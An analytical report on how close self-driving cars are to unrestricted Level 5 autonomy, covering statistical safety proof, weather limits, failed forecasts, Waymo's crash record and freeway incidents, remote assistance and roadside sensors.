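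Level 5 is almost certainly possible. J3016 requires only what a typically skilled driver can manage, and no known law of nature prevents a machine from doing the same. But this doesn't establish when Level 5 will arrive. A developer has to build the car and then show that it is safe in every condition it will meet, which could take longer than building it. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that nobody was claiming to have reached Level 5. Tesla's boldest promise since then, made in December, concerns 2027.

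### Rare events

Most drivers will never see a horse loose on a slip road or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way round a roundabout. But so many rare events like these are possible that a large fleet encounters some of them every week.

If a kind of event occurs *f* times per mile and the system fails fatally with probability *p* each time, it adds *f* × *p* to the death rate per mile. The total risk is the sum over all kinds of event. If there were 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the system would meet one of them every million miles. If it failed fatally in one event out of 50, it would kill somebody every 50 million miles, a death rate nearly double the American average for human drivers. Completely solving one kind of event would cut that rate by 0.001%.

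Real events are less evenly spread. Some, such as roadworks and fire engines, turn up often, so the early fixes bring large gains, and each further gain takes more work. A car can therefore drive well in a demonstration and still be years away from driving unsupervised. Engineers make faster progress with skills that cover many kinds of event, such as stopping for any large object in the lane, whether or not the software can identify it. Developers of learned driving models hope to get such skills from varied training data.

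A company can also estimate how likely the next unusual event is to be of a new kind. Under the Good–Turing estimate, that chance roughly equals the share of past unusual events that were the only one of their kind. If a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events and 300 were the only one of their kind, the next has about a 30% chance of being new. A Level 4 operator can lower that chance by excluding places that keep producing new kinds of events, but a Level 5 developer has to include them.

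### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

The simplest test is to drive a long way and see whether anybody dies. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a company needs to drive far enough that a fleet with a rate of *r* would have had only a 5% chance of getting through without a fatal crash:

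e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation in 2016. At the US fatality rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the result was about 275 million miles.

The distance has hardly changed since. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 fatality rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. The latest estimate from NHTSA, the road safety regulator, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million. The full-year figure is better to use because the first half of a year can look safer than the whole, as it did in 2025, when the first-half rate was 1.05.

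A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to cover 272 million miles. Waymo's fleet averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026, and at that rate it would cover the same distance in about 16 months. So at least one company could now complete a test that looked hopeless in 2016.

Even a system exactly twice as safe as the average driver has only a 22% chance of covering 272 million miles without a fatal crash. If it has one such crash, the company needs about 431 million miles in total to reach the same confidence. The formula also treats each death as a separate crash. Some crashes kill several people, so fatal crashes are a little rarer than deaths, and the true distance is a little longer. Each major update also changes the software that produced the driving record, so the company has to argue that the old record still applies.

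Comparing a city taxi with the national average is also rather crude, since the average includes drunk drivers and fast country roads. Comparing it with human drivers on the same streets is fairer but takes more data.

### Why snow needs its own evidence

Suppose that 2% of driving takes place on snow. To collect 272 million miles on snow, a fleet with that share of snow driving would have to drive 50 times as far in total, or 13.6 billion miles. At Waymo's pace in the spring, that would take 67 years. The company could shorten this a great deal by sending more cars to snowy cities or by growing. If the death rate per mile is higher on snow than on dry roads, the car also has a weaker standard to meet there, and at twice the death rate it would need only half the distance.

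A good overall record can't replace this evidence. If 2% of miles are driven on snow, a car with half the human death rate on clear roads and ten times the human rate on snow would have an overall rate of 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.69 of the human rate. It would look 31% safer than people despite the danger on snow. An overall rate could also hide poor performance in floods, on gravel tracks or in any other rare condition. Combinations of conditions take even more driving to test. For example, if a tenth of snowy driving happens on unlit country roads, direct evidence about those roads in snow takes 500 times the original distance.

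Level 4 has a big advantage because its developer can, for example, leave snow out of the operating domain, prove the car is safe in the remaining conditions, and add snow when the evidence is good enough. A Level 5 developer has to prove the car is safe in every condition before removing the driver, or assume that success in some conditions guarantees safety in others.

### Can developers get by with fewer miles?

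One way is to count injury crashes. Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped to found the California PATH research programme, gives US figures for 2011 in *What "Self-Driving" Cars Will Really Look Like* (Scientific American, 2016). A fatal crash happened about once in every 3.3 million hours of driving, and an injury crash about once in every 64,000. Injury crashes are therefore about 50 times as common, so a company needs about a fiftieth of the driving to learn how often its cars have them. At an average of 30 mph, the no-crash test would take less than 6 million miles, which Waymo covers in under two weeks. Even on snow, which makes up 2% of driving, the test would take about 290 million miles of ordinary driving.

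This reply makes it practical to compare a fleet with human drivers city by city, and perhaps season by season. But it assumes that a system with few injury crashes will also have few fatal ones. An automated car may be very good at avoiding low-speed crashes, which cause many of the injuries, and still have a rare fault that kills people at 60 mph.

Engineers can also use simulation to replay a child running out from behind a van a million times, varying the speed or the depth of snow each time. This gives a good estimate of *p*, the chance of failure, for events that somebody has thought of. It does much less to establish *f*, how often each event happens on real roads, and the sum still omits events that nobody has thought of. A simulated winter also has to match how tyres behave on ice and how slush affects the sensors, which engineers can check only by driving in real winter conditions.

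Shladover doubted that existing methods could verify such software. He pointed out that half the cost of a new aircraft goes on verifying and validating its software, although an autopilot rarely has to deal with more than one or two other aircraft and has tens of seconds to decide. A car must track dozens of objects and react in fractions of a second. He also worried that cars with machine learning would each keep learning separately, so two identical vehicles would behave very differently after a year. The industry has mostly avoided that problem by training the software centrally and sending the same update to every car.

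Supervised driving produces far more miles than either. By the spring of 2026, Tesla's customers had driven nearly the 10 billion supervised miles that Elon Musk had set in January as the threshold for safe unsupervised driving, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). That is more than 35 times the distance in the RAND test. But the crash record of a supervised car measures the software and the driver together, and the driver steps in at the moments that matter most. Tesla would have to work out what its software would have done each time if the driver had not intervened, which again requires simulation.

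Finally, skills learned in one place may carry over to another. A car that recognises cyclists in Phoenix will recognise most of them in Denver, so it is too strict to treat every condition as a fresh start. In the tests on unfamiliar streets, learned models kept most of their skill, though serious failures became more common. Other skills have to change with the conditions. A car that stops from 25 mph in 9 metres on a dry road needs 31 metres if packed snow cuts its braking to 2 metres per second squared, so it has to spot the same cyclist much sooner or drive much more slowly. A developer can reasonably ask to drive fewer than 272 million miles on snow, but there is no agreed way to work out how many fewer.

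### Snow, floods and unfamiliar roads in late 2026

Brooks recalls that in the early days Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi service that General Motors has since closed, would shut down at a hint of fog. By October 2025, Waymo's cars could drive in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), but the company was still working on snow.

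In his January scorecard, Brooks noted that Waymo hadn't promised a date for starting service in cities that regularly get a lot of snow. By September it had opened to the public in Denver (Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), where the planned area covered most of the city (Chuang (2026), *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). In October the company began testing without a driver in downtown Detroit (Kast and Grainer (2026), *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). In November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) described the state's snow and ice as a test still to come for both Waymo and Tesla.

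A company can run a service in a snowy city without running it in snow. Waymo's August filing still excluded widespread snow and ice, and no company has been confirmed to carry passengers through heavy snow with no driver on board. Denver's first winter with a public service should show whether any does.

Floods have caused more trouble. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, in San Antonio according to The Next Web (2026). By Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software on up to 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), restricted driving where and when the flood risk was high, and started work on a permanent fix. Better sensors alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the car had already detected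 the water. A simulator would have exposed the fault only if somebody had modelled a flood on a fast road and specified that slowing down was not enough.

During a storm in San Francisco in November, a Waymo erred on the side of caution when it stopped in front of water spouting from the manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes, as Barmann (2026) describes in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. Under J3016, a Level 5 car may wait at a flood that no competent driver could cross, but not where people are driving past in the next lane.

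Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026), and paused it again from 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms and the highest tides of the year. The city had asked everybody to avoid nonessential travel (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026), so Waymo may have paused the second time as much to follow that request as because of any limit of the cars. Still, people with their own cars could decide for themselves which trips were essential.

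Neither Waymo nor Tesla sends driverless cars down rural roads it hasn't checked. Waymo maps every area first, and Tesla's driverless taxis work inside metropolitan zones, where they keep to low-speed routes and largely avoid highways, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*.

Neolix, a Beijing company that runs delivery vans, may have the broadest driverless deployment by number of places. Ang reports that the company counts more than 32,000 Level 4 vans, which have permits in more than 300 Chinese cities and regions and have driven 300 million km. They drive into fish markets and building-material markets, which are much less orderly than a main road. A delivery van can stop and wait more often than a taxi can, and its operator can choose which deliveries to give it. Even so, Neolix has shown that a Level 4 operator can cover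 many places without claiming to cover them all.

Self-driving cars still need a person in the driver's seat in unfamiliar countries. Tesla's filing for the third quarter of 2026 showed more than 100,000 customers for its supervised system in nine EU countries, according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). People also supervised Wayve's cars on its 90-city tour.

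### What company forecasts have been worth

Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions by major executives about self-driving cars, which he presents as a snapshot from 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 of them had fallen due, some as much as seven years earlier. By his count, which is strict and excludes taxis that rely on remote assistance, none had come true, even late. He also points out that "self-driving car" meant something different in 2017, when people pictured a family car that would go wherever its passengers told it. The term now refers to taxis that operate only within a set area.

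Musk has offered the most dates. The table combines those that Electrek, Lambert and Ehsan report.

| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 2018 | Missed |
| A million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; the fleet has about 1,300 vehicles |
| Unsupervised driving | June 2025 | Tesla opened a taxi service that month, with an employee in each car |
| Unsupervised driving in customers' cars (Musk, spring 2026) | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Tesla postponed it in October |
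| The same, but only inside Tesla's taxi zones (Ashok Elluswamy, October 2026) | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Driverless systems that work "everywhere on Earth" (Musk, December 2026) | 2027 | Not yet due |

In the spring, Tesla said unsupervised driving in customers' cars was two quarters away. In October it still said two quarters, but it had narrowed the promise. Owners would add their cars to Tesla's own taxi network, and the cars would drive themselves only where that network already operates.

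In the spring, Musk blamed the delay on complex intersections, bad weather and "bad road markings". He said that Tesla would release the software gradually, as it confirmed that each area was safe, which is a description of Level 4. He added that a large rollout made no sense while major improvements to the software's architecture were on the way. Electrek objected that there will always be another improvement on the way. That is a little unfair, since waiting a few months for a much safer version is sensible. But a new architecture also weakens the evidence from the miles that customers drove with the old one.

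At a shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he was 99% confident that the driverless system would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Minutes later he urged caution about expansion and said Tesla was slow to sell the Cybercab because the car has no controls. Ehsan notes that the forecast is Musk's own, not company guidance, and that each country would still have to give permission.

Tesla might come close to making a car that can complete a trip almost anywhere, since its supervised cars already drive in many countries. But to show by the end of 2027 that the system is as safe without supervision as human drivers, even in ordinary conditions, its driverless cars would have to average nearly 5 million miles a week with no deaths, more than eight times their best week up to mid-October. The fleet is growing fast enough to make this conceivable, but those miles would provide almost no evidence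 of how safely the cars drive in Norwegian snow.

### Sceptics have been wrong too

Brooks's forecast for city taxis was eight years too pessimistic, and his more recent judgements looked too pessimistic within months. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that taxis without a steering wheel were years from realistic deployment. Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, began carrying riders in Austin that September. He also thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten American cities by the end of the year, and it was in 14 by September. His forecast that such services won't cover 50 of the country's 100 biggest cities before 2028 is still open.

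In 2016, Shladover correctly predicted that Level 4 would arrive within about ten years. But he expected it to be used most widely in private cars on mapped freeways in fair weather, with shuttles and buses kept apart from fast traffic. Like Evans, he didn't foresee that robotaxis would manage city streets before freeways.

He used to say that Level 5 would not be feasible until after 2040, but people then quoted him as saying that it would arrive in 2040. So he changed his answer to 2075, adding that it could come sooner, "But not by much." The article gives no calculation behind that year, and he seems to have chosen it more to correct the misunderstanding than to give an estimate.

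Executives have tended to promise cars that can drive anywhere sooner than they could deliver them, while sceptics have expected self-driving cars in limited areas to take longer than they did. Both groups may have misjudged how much easier automated driving is within a limited area. Because of that difference in difficulty, Waymo's rapid growth since 2024 doesn't mean Level 5 is imminent, and the failed promises of 2017 are poor grounds for doubting that Level 4 will keep spreading.

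Forecasts made in 2026 also mix the two. Liu Xuan of DeepRoute.ai said in December that cars would operate without drivers on a large scale within three years, once developers had more data for what he called "long-tail problems". Ang contrasts this with a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that automated vehicles could be as common as household appliances by 2040. Neither forecast requires Level 5, and they are compatible because a large fleet in a few dozen cities would fulfil Liu's prediction while leaving most households without an automated vehicle.

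The best reason to expect Level 5 sooner than the record suggests is that developers now build driving systems on general-purpose AI models, which they can replace as better ones appear. A model whose training covers what floods are and why people avoid them has an advantage over one trained only on driving data. That could sharply reduce *p* for events that no engineer has listed, but it wouldn't reduce the number of miles needed to prove that reduction. A convincing Level 5 car therefore looks very unlikely by the end of 2027, though nobody has a sound basis for ruling one out in the 2030s.

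### What would Level 5 add to a wide Level 4?

If a Level 4 car can handle 98% of driving, Level 5 adds only the last 2% and takes a great deal of extra testing. That isn't worth it for owners who can take the wheel on the few days when the car can't drive itself.

The trade-off is better for people who can't drive and for anyone who buys a Cybercab. Tesla plans to sell it to individuals for about $30,000 plus about $300 a month, though Musk expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of the fleet, as Ehsan reports.

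Reliability matters to cities too. The missing 2% is concentrated in events such as snowstorms and floods, which take the whole fleet off the road at once. Brooks warned in January that if robotaxis become a critical part of a city's transport but stop in weather that human drivers can manage, the result could be "a logistical nightmare". San Francisco had a mild version of this problem in the week of Thanksgiving. As more residents give up their own cars and more taxi drivers leave the trade, fewer people will be able to step in on such days.

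That is a good argument for extending Level 4 into snow and heavy rain, where many people need to travel, but a much weaker one for making the same car handle every farm track. A developer can address conditions in order of how many people they prevent from travelling, and at each step it will have something to sell and a specific claim to test. A city can help with some of these conditions by clearing snow or reporting flooded streets, without waiting for Level 5.

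## How driverless services have performed on unmodified roads

Level 4 robotaxis have driven enough on ordinary streets for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Most of the American evidence concerns Waymo, the only U.S. operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

### How large the services are

Sources disagree about how many places Waymo serves. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported 15 metropolitan areas in mid-November 2026. A day earlier, Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reported 13 "operating areas". Waymo was in 14 cities in September and opened in San Diego in October, so 15 is probably right. The lower figure may come from an older list or one that counts neighbouring cities together.

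In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Fortune reported the same month that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, or about 16 a day per car. Weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that they could reach a million by early 2026 at that rate. Instead, they roughly doubled in the 19 months after April 2025.

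Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas in a purpose-built vehicle. In January Brooks called it a "very distant" second to Waymo. Tesla's robotaxi fleet has since reached about 1,300 vehicles. The largest Chinese service, Baidu's Apollo Go, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo had given that April. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had about 1,000 robotaxis at the start of 2026.

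### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas. It calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Its own cars had about 180, 82% fewer.

The human figure is an estimate, and Waymo builds it in four steps:

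1. It takes police crash records and traffic volumes for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road it is comparing. It leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. When a Waymo hits somebody else's car, only the Waymo counts towards its fleet's total. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they are.
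3. It adds injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which the federal regulator puts at 32% of the total.
4. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, the benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, even if most residents drive mainly in the suburbs.

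For its own cars, Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault, using the reports that federal rules require it to file. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest step to question, because it applies a national estimate to particular cities. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, but Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

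| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate differs by less than a factor of two between these cities, while the human benchmark differs by more than a factor of three. The percentage reduction in each city therefore depends mostly on how often human drivers crash there and how thoroughly the police record those crashes. A new city would not necessarily see the same 82% reduction.

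### What other researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Driverless companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report, so IIHS reviewed 736 crash reports and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have taken to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.3 per million. Collision Repair Mag gives the human total as 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for these crashes overall and 81% lower for those that caused injuries, which is very close to Waymo's own result.

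The two analyses differ widely on San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, and IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes. IIHS included minor crashes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. If the police there seldom record small collisions, human drivers look safer than they are. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so the 4% difference means very little.

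A robotaxi with nobody on board can't injure its own occupants, which makes its injury record look better. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the human crashes in the comparison and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was carrying passengers. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the difference in crash severity, but they don't explain why there were fewer crashes. Waymo answers the concern about empty cars well by pointing out that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

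Another objection is that Waymo compares new cars with everything on the road, including old ones without automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general, and 90% lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re led that study in collaboration with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

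Waymo's advantage varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against a predicted 169, a reduction of only 48%, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Jang's results suggest that other drivers cause most front-to-rear collisions, which would limit how many better software could prevent. In the more serious ones, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

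### What the safety figures leave out

Waymo's comparison covers five of its 15 areas and no freeways. None of the five gets much snow. People crash more often late at night, but Waymo hasn't adjusted for time of day because it lacks data on how far they drive at each hour. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the driving is restricted to mapped urban roads. The record can't show how the cars would perform on a country road, in a blizzard or in a city that Waymo hasn't prepared for.

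Waymo's record also can't yet show much about deaths. The total of 271.3 million miles nearly equals the distance in RAND's no-fatality test, but Waymo says it needs more miles before it can compare fatal crashes separately. It counts about three crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, against a benchmark of 58.

Other companies could have very different records. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox because neither disclosed its driverless mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, said current data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

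Within these limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do on mapped city streets in mild climates, and nobody had to alter the streets first. But the 82% figure doesn't include failures such as blocking a junction or driving through closed lanes without hitting anything, and Waymo's two best-known failures were of this kind.

### The San Francisco power cut

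On 20 December 2025, a power cut started in a small part of San Francisco in the late morning and spread to large parts of the city by nightfall. Under local rules, drivers must treat a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop. Waymo's cars were designed to follow this rule, but some blocked junctions while waiting for remote workers to answer their requests for confirmation.

A small shortage of staff can quickly turn such requests into a long queue. Suppose the cars send ten requests a minute and each takes two minutes to answer. Twenty people can keep up. If only 12 are on duty, they answer six a minute, and after half an hour 120 cars are waiting. A car waiting at a junction also blocks the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymos. (These numbers are invented. Waymo did not disclose how many people were working or whether it called in more, as Brooks points out.)

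Waymo said three days later that it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. When city officials asked people to stay off the streets, the company paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its longer-term fix was to send the cars information about outages.

Brooks compares the confirmations to a debugging feature that the engineers should have made unnecessary before deploying so many cars. That is a little harsh, because requesting confirmation is sensible when one car meets one broken signal. The mistake was to plan for requests that arrive independently. A power cut affects every car in the area at once, so a larger fleet lengthens the queue unless the staff or the software can handle the extra requests.

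The city could have prevented most of the trouble by fitting backup batteries to its signals, which would also have helped human drivers. A live list of dark signals would have been useful too, but Waymo hardly needed one, because once a dozen of its cars had reported dark signals in the same district, its computers had enough information to recognise a power cut. Human drivers got through the same junctions by following a simple rule, which was already in the cars' software. Either better software or more people to answer the cars' requests would have been enough.

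### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks began in Phoenix, with one incident on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, according to Quartz. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area went around traffic cones and drove through lanes where crews were working. A passenger quoted in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) wrote that the car swerved around lorries and sped away from the police, and that they felt "utterly helpless". Some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

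Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. From 16 June it installed software meant to detect and avoid closed construction zones, according to a repost of the federal recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway rides resumed on 29 July.

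The fix did not last. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, California Highway Patrol cars were driving ahead of traffic on Interstate 280 to slow it down, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. A Waymo tried to pass them and briefly used the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it.

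On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covers both testing and passenger service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people and equipment were present. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the cars did this after the earlier restrictions and corrective measures that followed the incidents in May.

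The same day, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Its rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must convince the DMV that it has corrected the faults. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable.

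Eleven incidents in under six weeks, after a recall for the same fault, aren't isolated, although Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also pointed out that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything on Route 101, but that is limited reassurance for a road crew.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo still had no fix by 30 November except keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer and there was a collision. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

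Federal investigators are asking why Waymo's cars still pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo updated its software to address this in late 2025, but most of the violations took place after the update.

### Would changes to the road have helped?

People could see the cones and closure signs that Waymo's cars drove past, so the roads weren't missing any equipment. Software that handled closures as well as an attentive driver would have prevented those incidents. But Waymo had already tried one software fix, and its cars entered closed lanes again within months. The school-bus violations also recurred after a fix. Because these faults have persisted, a second source of information is worth having, even if a finished car wouldn't need it.

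A notice from the road operator could alert the car to a closure that its software misses. If the software misses one closure in 1,000 and the notices omit one in 20, both will fail in one closure out of 20,000, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because a crew that closes a lane in a hurry is likely to put out fewer cones and also to forget the notice. Notices are more useful for planned overnight roadworks, because the operator knows about them hours or days ahead and Waymo can choose another route before the car sets off.

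Advance notice helps much less with a traffic break, which officers may start suddenly. Under rules that California approved in April, emergency officials can electronically order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. At 65 mph, a car travels more than two miles in that time. A transmitter in the patrol car could warn a driverless car much sooner, but the driverless car would still have to behave properly around patrol cars without one.

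The collision at the hand-directed junction most closely matches the concern Ng and Lin raised in 2016. An electronic instruction would have stayed valid when the car lost sight of the officer, but the car's memory of the last signal it saw would also have stayed valid, and that requires no new equipment for the police.

| Failure | Would a road-side change have prevented it? | Would better software have prevented it? | What was needed |
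|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions blocked in the 2025 power cut | Largely, with backup batteries for the signals | Yes, by crossing without confirmation; more remote staff would also have helped | Software or staff |
| Cars in closed freeway lanes | Often, if crews had published accurate notices and the cars had used them | Yes, but the June fix did not hold | Both, until the software is reliable |
| Attempt to pass a police traffic break | Only with a transmitter in the patrol car | Yes | Software |
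| Collision after losing sight of an officer | Possibly, with an electronic instruction | Yes; Waymo has updated it | Software |
| Passing stopped school buses | Unlikely; the buses already flash red lights | Yes, but violations continued after an update | Software |

Better software could in principle have prevented every failure in the table, so none of them shows that driverless cars need different roads. The freeway closures are the best argument for roadside help, but that help would consist of information and would not require changing the road itself.

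### How much help do the cars get from people?

There is little public evidence on remote assistance. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. If all the cars were on the road, each could have an assistant's attention for at most 2.3% of the time on average. The true limit is somewhat higher because some cars are parked or charging at any given time. Cruise's chief executive gave a similar figure in 2023, saying that remote staff were helping its cars 2% to 4% of the time.

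These numbers rule out someone secretly driving each car remotely, but they don't show how often the cars request help, how difficult the requests are, or what would have happened if nobody had responded.

People also do physical work for the fleet. Brooks describes how Waymo uses an app called Honk to pay people around $20 to fix small problems, such as a door left open by a passenger. Tow-truck drivers use the same app to find cars with more serious problems. In Jang's crash data, only the automated car needed towing in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle in 159. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

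Waymo responds to doubts like Brooks's by saying that remote assistance has been part of its design from the start and that an independent audit found its cars autonomous by the industry's standards. IIHS also classes them as Level 4. Like remote advice, closing doors and towing cars do not affect the level, since neither is part of driving.

A better test is what the car does when nobody answers its request for help. During the power cut, the cars waiting for a reply stood still. J3016 allows a Level 4 car to stop in its lane if it can't continue, so stopping doesn't disqualify them from Level 4. It was still a poor outcome at a busy junction, because a stopped car may block a fire engine.

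Federal crash data don't show for every company whether a car was driving itself. On the crash forms, Waymo lists the operator of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise used to enter "remote". Jang found 456 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with the operator listed as "none", and 455 of them involved Waymo. Including remote operators raises the total to 576, but in some of the added incidents a person may have been steering from a distance, which J3016 doesn't count as automation. Regulators could resolve this by requiring companies to log each remote session and state whether the person gave advice or drove. The same logs would show a city how many requests a fleet normally makes, and how many it could handle if the lights went out again.

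## What roadside sensors and road data add

Better software could have prevented most of Waymo's failures, but it can't extend a car's view around a corner. Roadside sensors can detect a cyclist behind a lorry or traffic around a bend, and even Templeton would allow an exception to his law in such cases. Signal data and roadworks notices give the car information that the road's operator already has.

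### From a roadside camera to the brakes

Suppose a child is about to walk out from behind a parked van, within view of a roadside camera. The warning reaches an approaching car in five steps:

1. A camera, radar or lidar on a lamp post records the scene.
2. A computer near the post picks out the child and works out their position on a map. To do this it needs to know exactly where the sensor is and which way it points.
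3. The computer writes a message with the child's position and speed, the time of the measurement and how confident it is that this is a pedestrian. The European standards body ETSI published a format for such messages in June 2023.
4. A transmitter sends the message straight to nearby cars by V2X radio, or through the mobile network.
5. The car checks who sent the message, allows for the delay, compares it with its own sensor data and decides whether to brake.

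How fast this has to happen depends on the hazard. *自動運転時代を見据えた次世代のITSの推進*, the Japanese transport ministry's plan for the roadside systems of about 2030, classes merging traffic and people at junctions as hazards that a roadside computer must handle within milliseconds. Warnings of roadworks, debris and bad weather can take seconds and go through a central server.

The last step is the hardest, because the car's own sensors can't confirm that a child is there if they can't see the child. One cautious rule is to let a message slow the car down but never speed it up or send it into a junction. A false message could then make the car brake needlessly but not drive into somebody.

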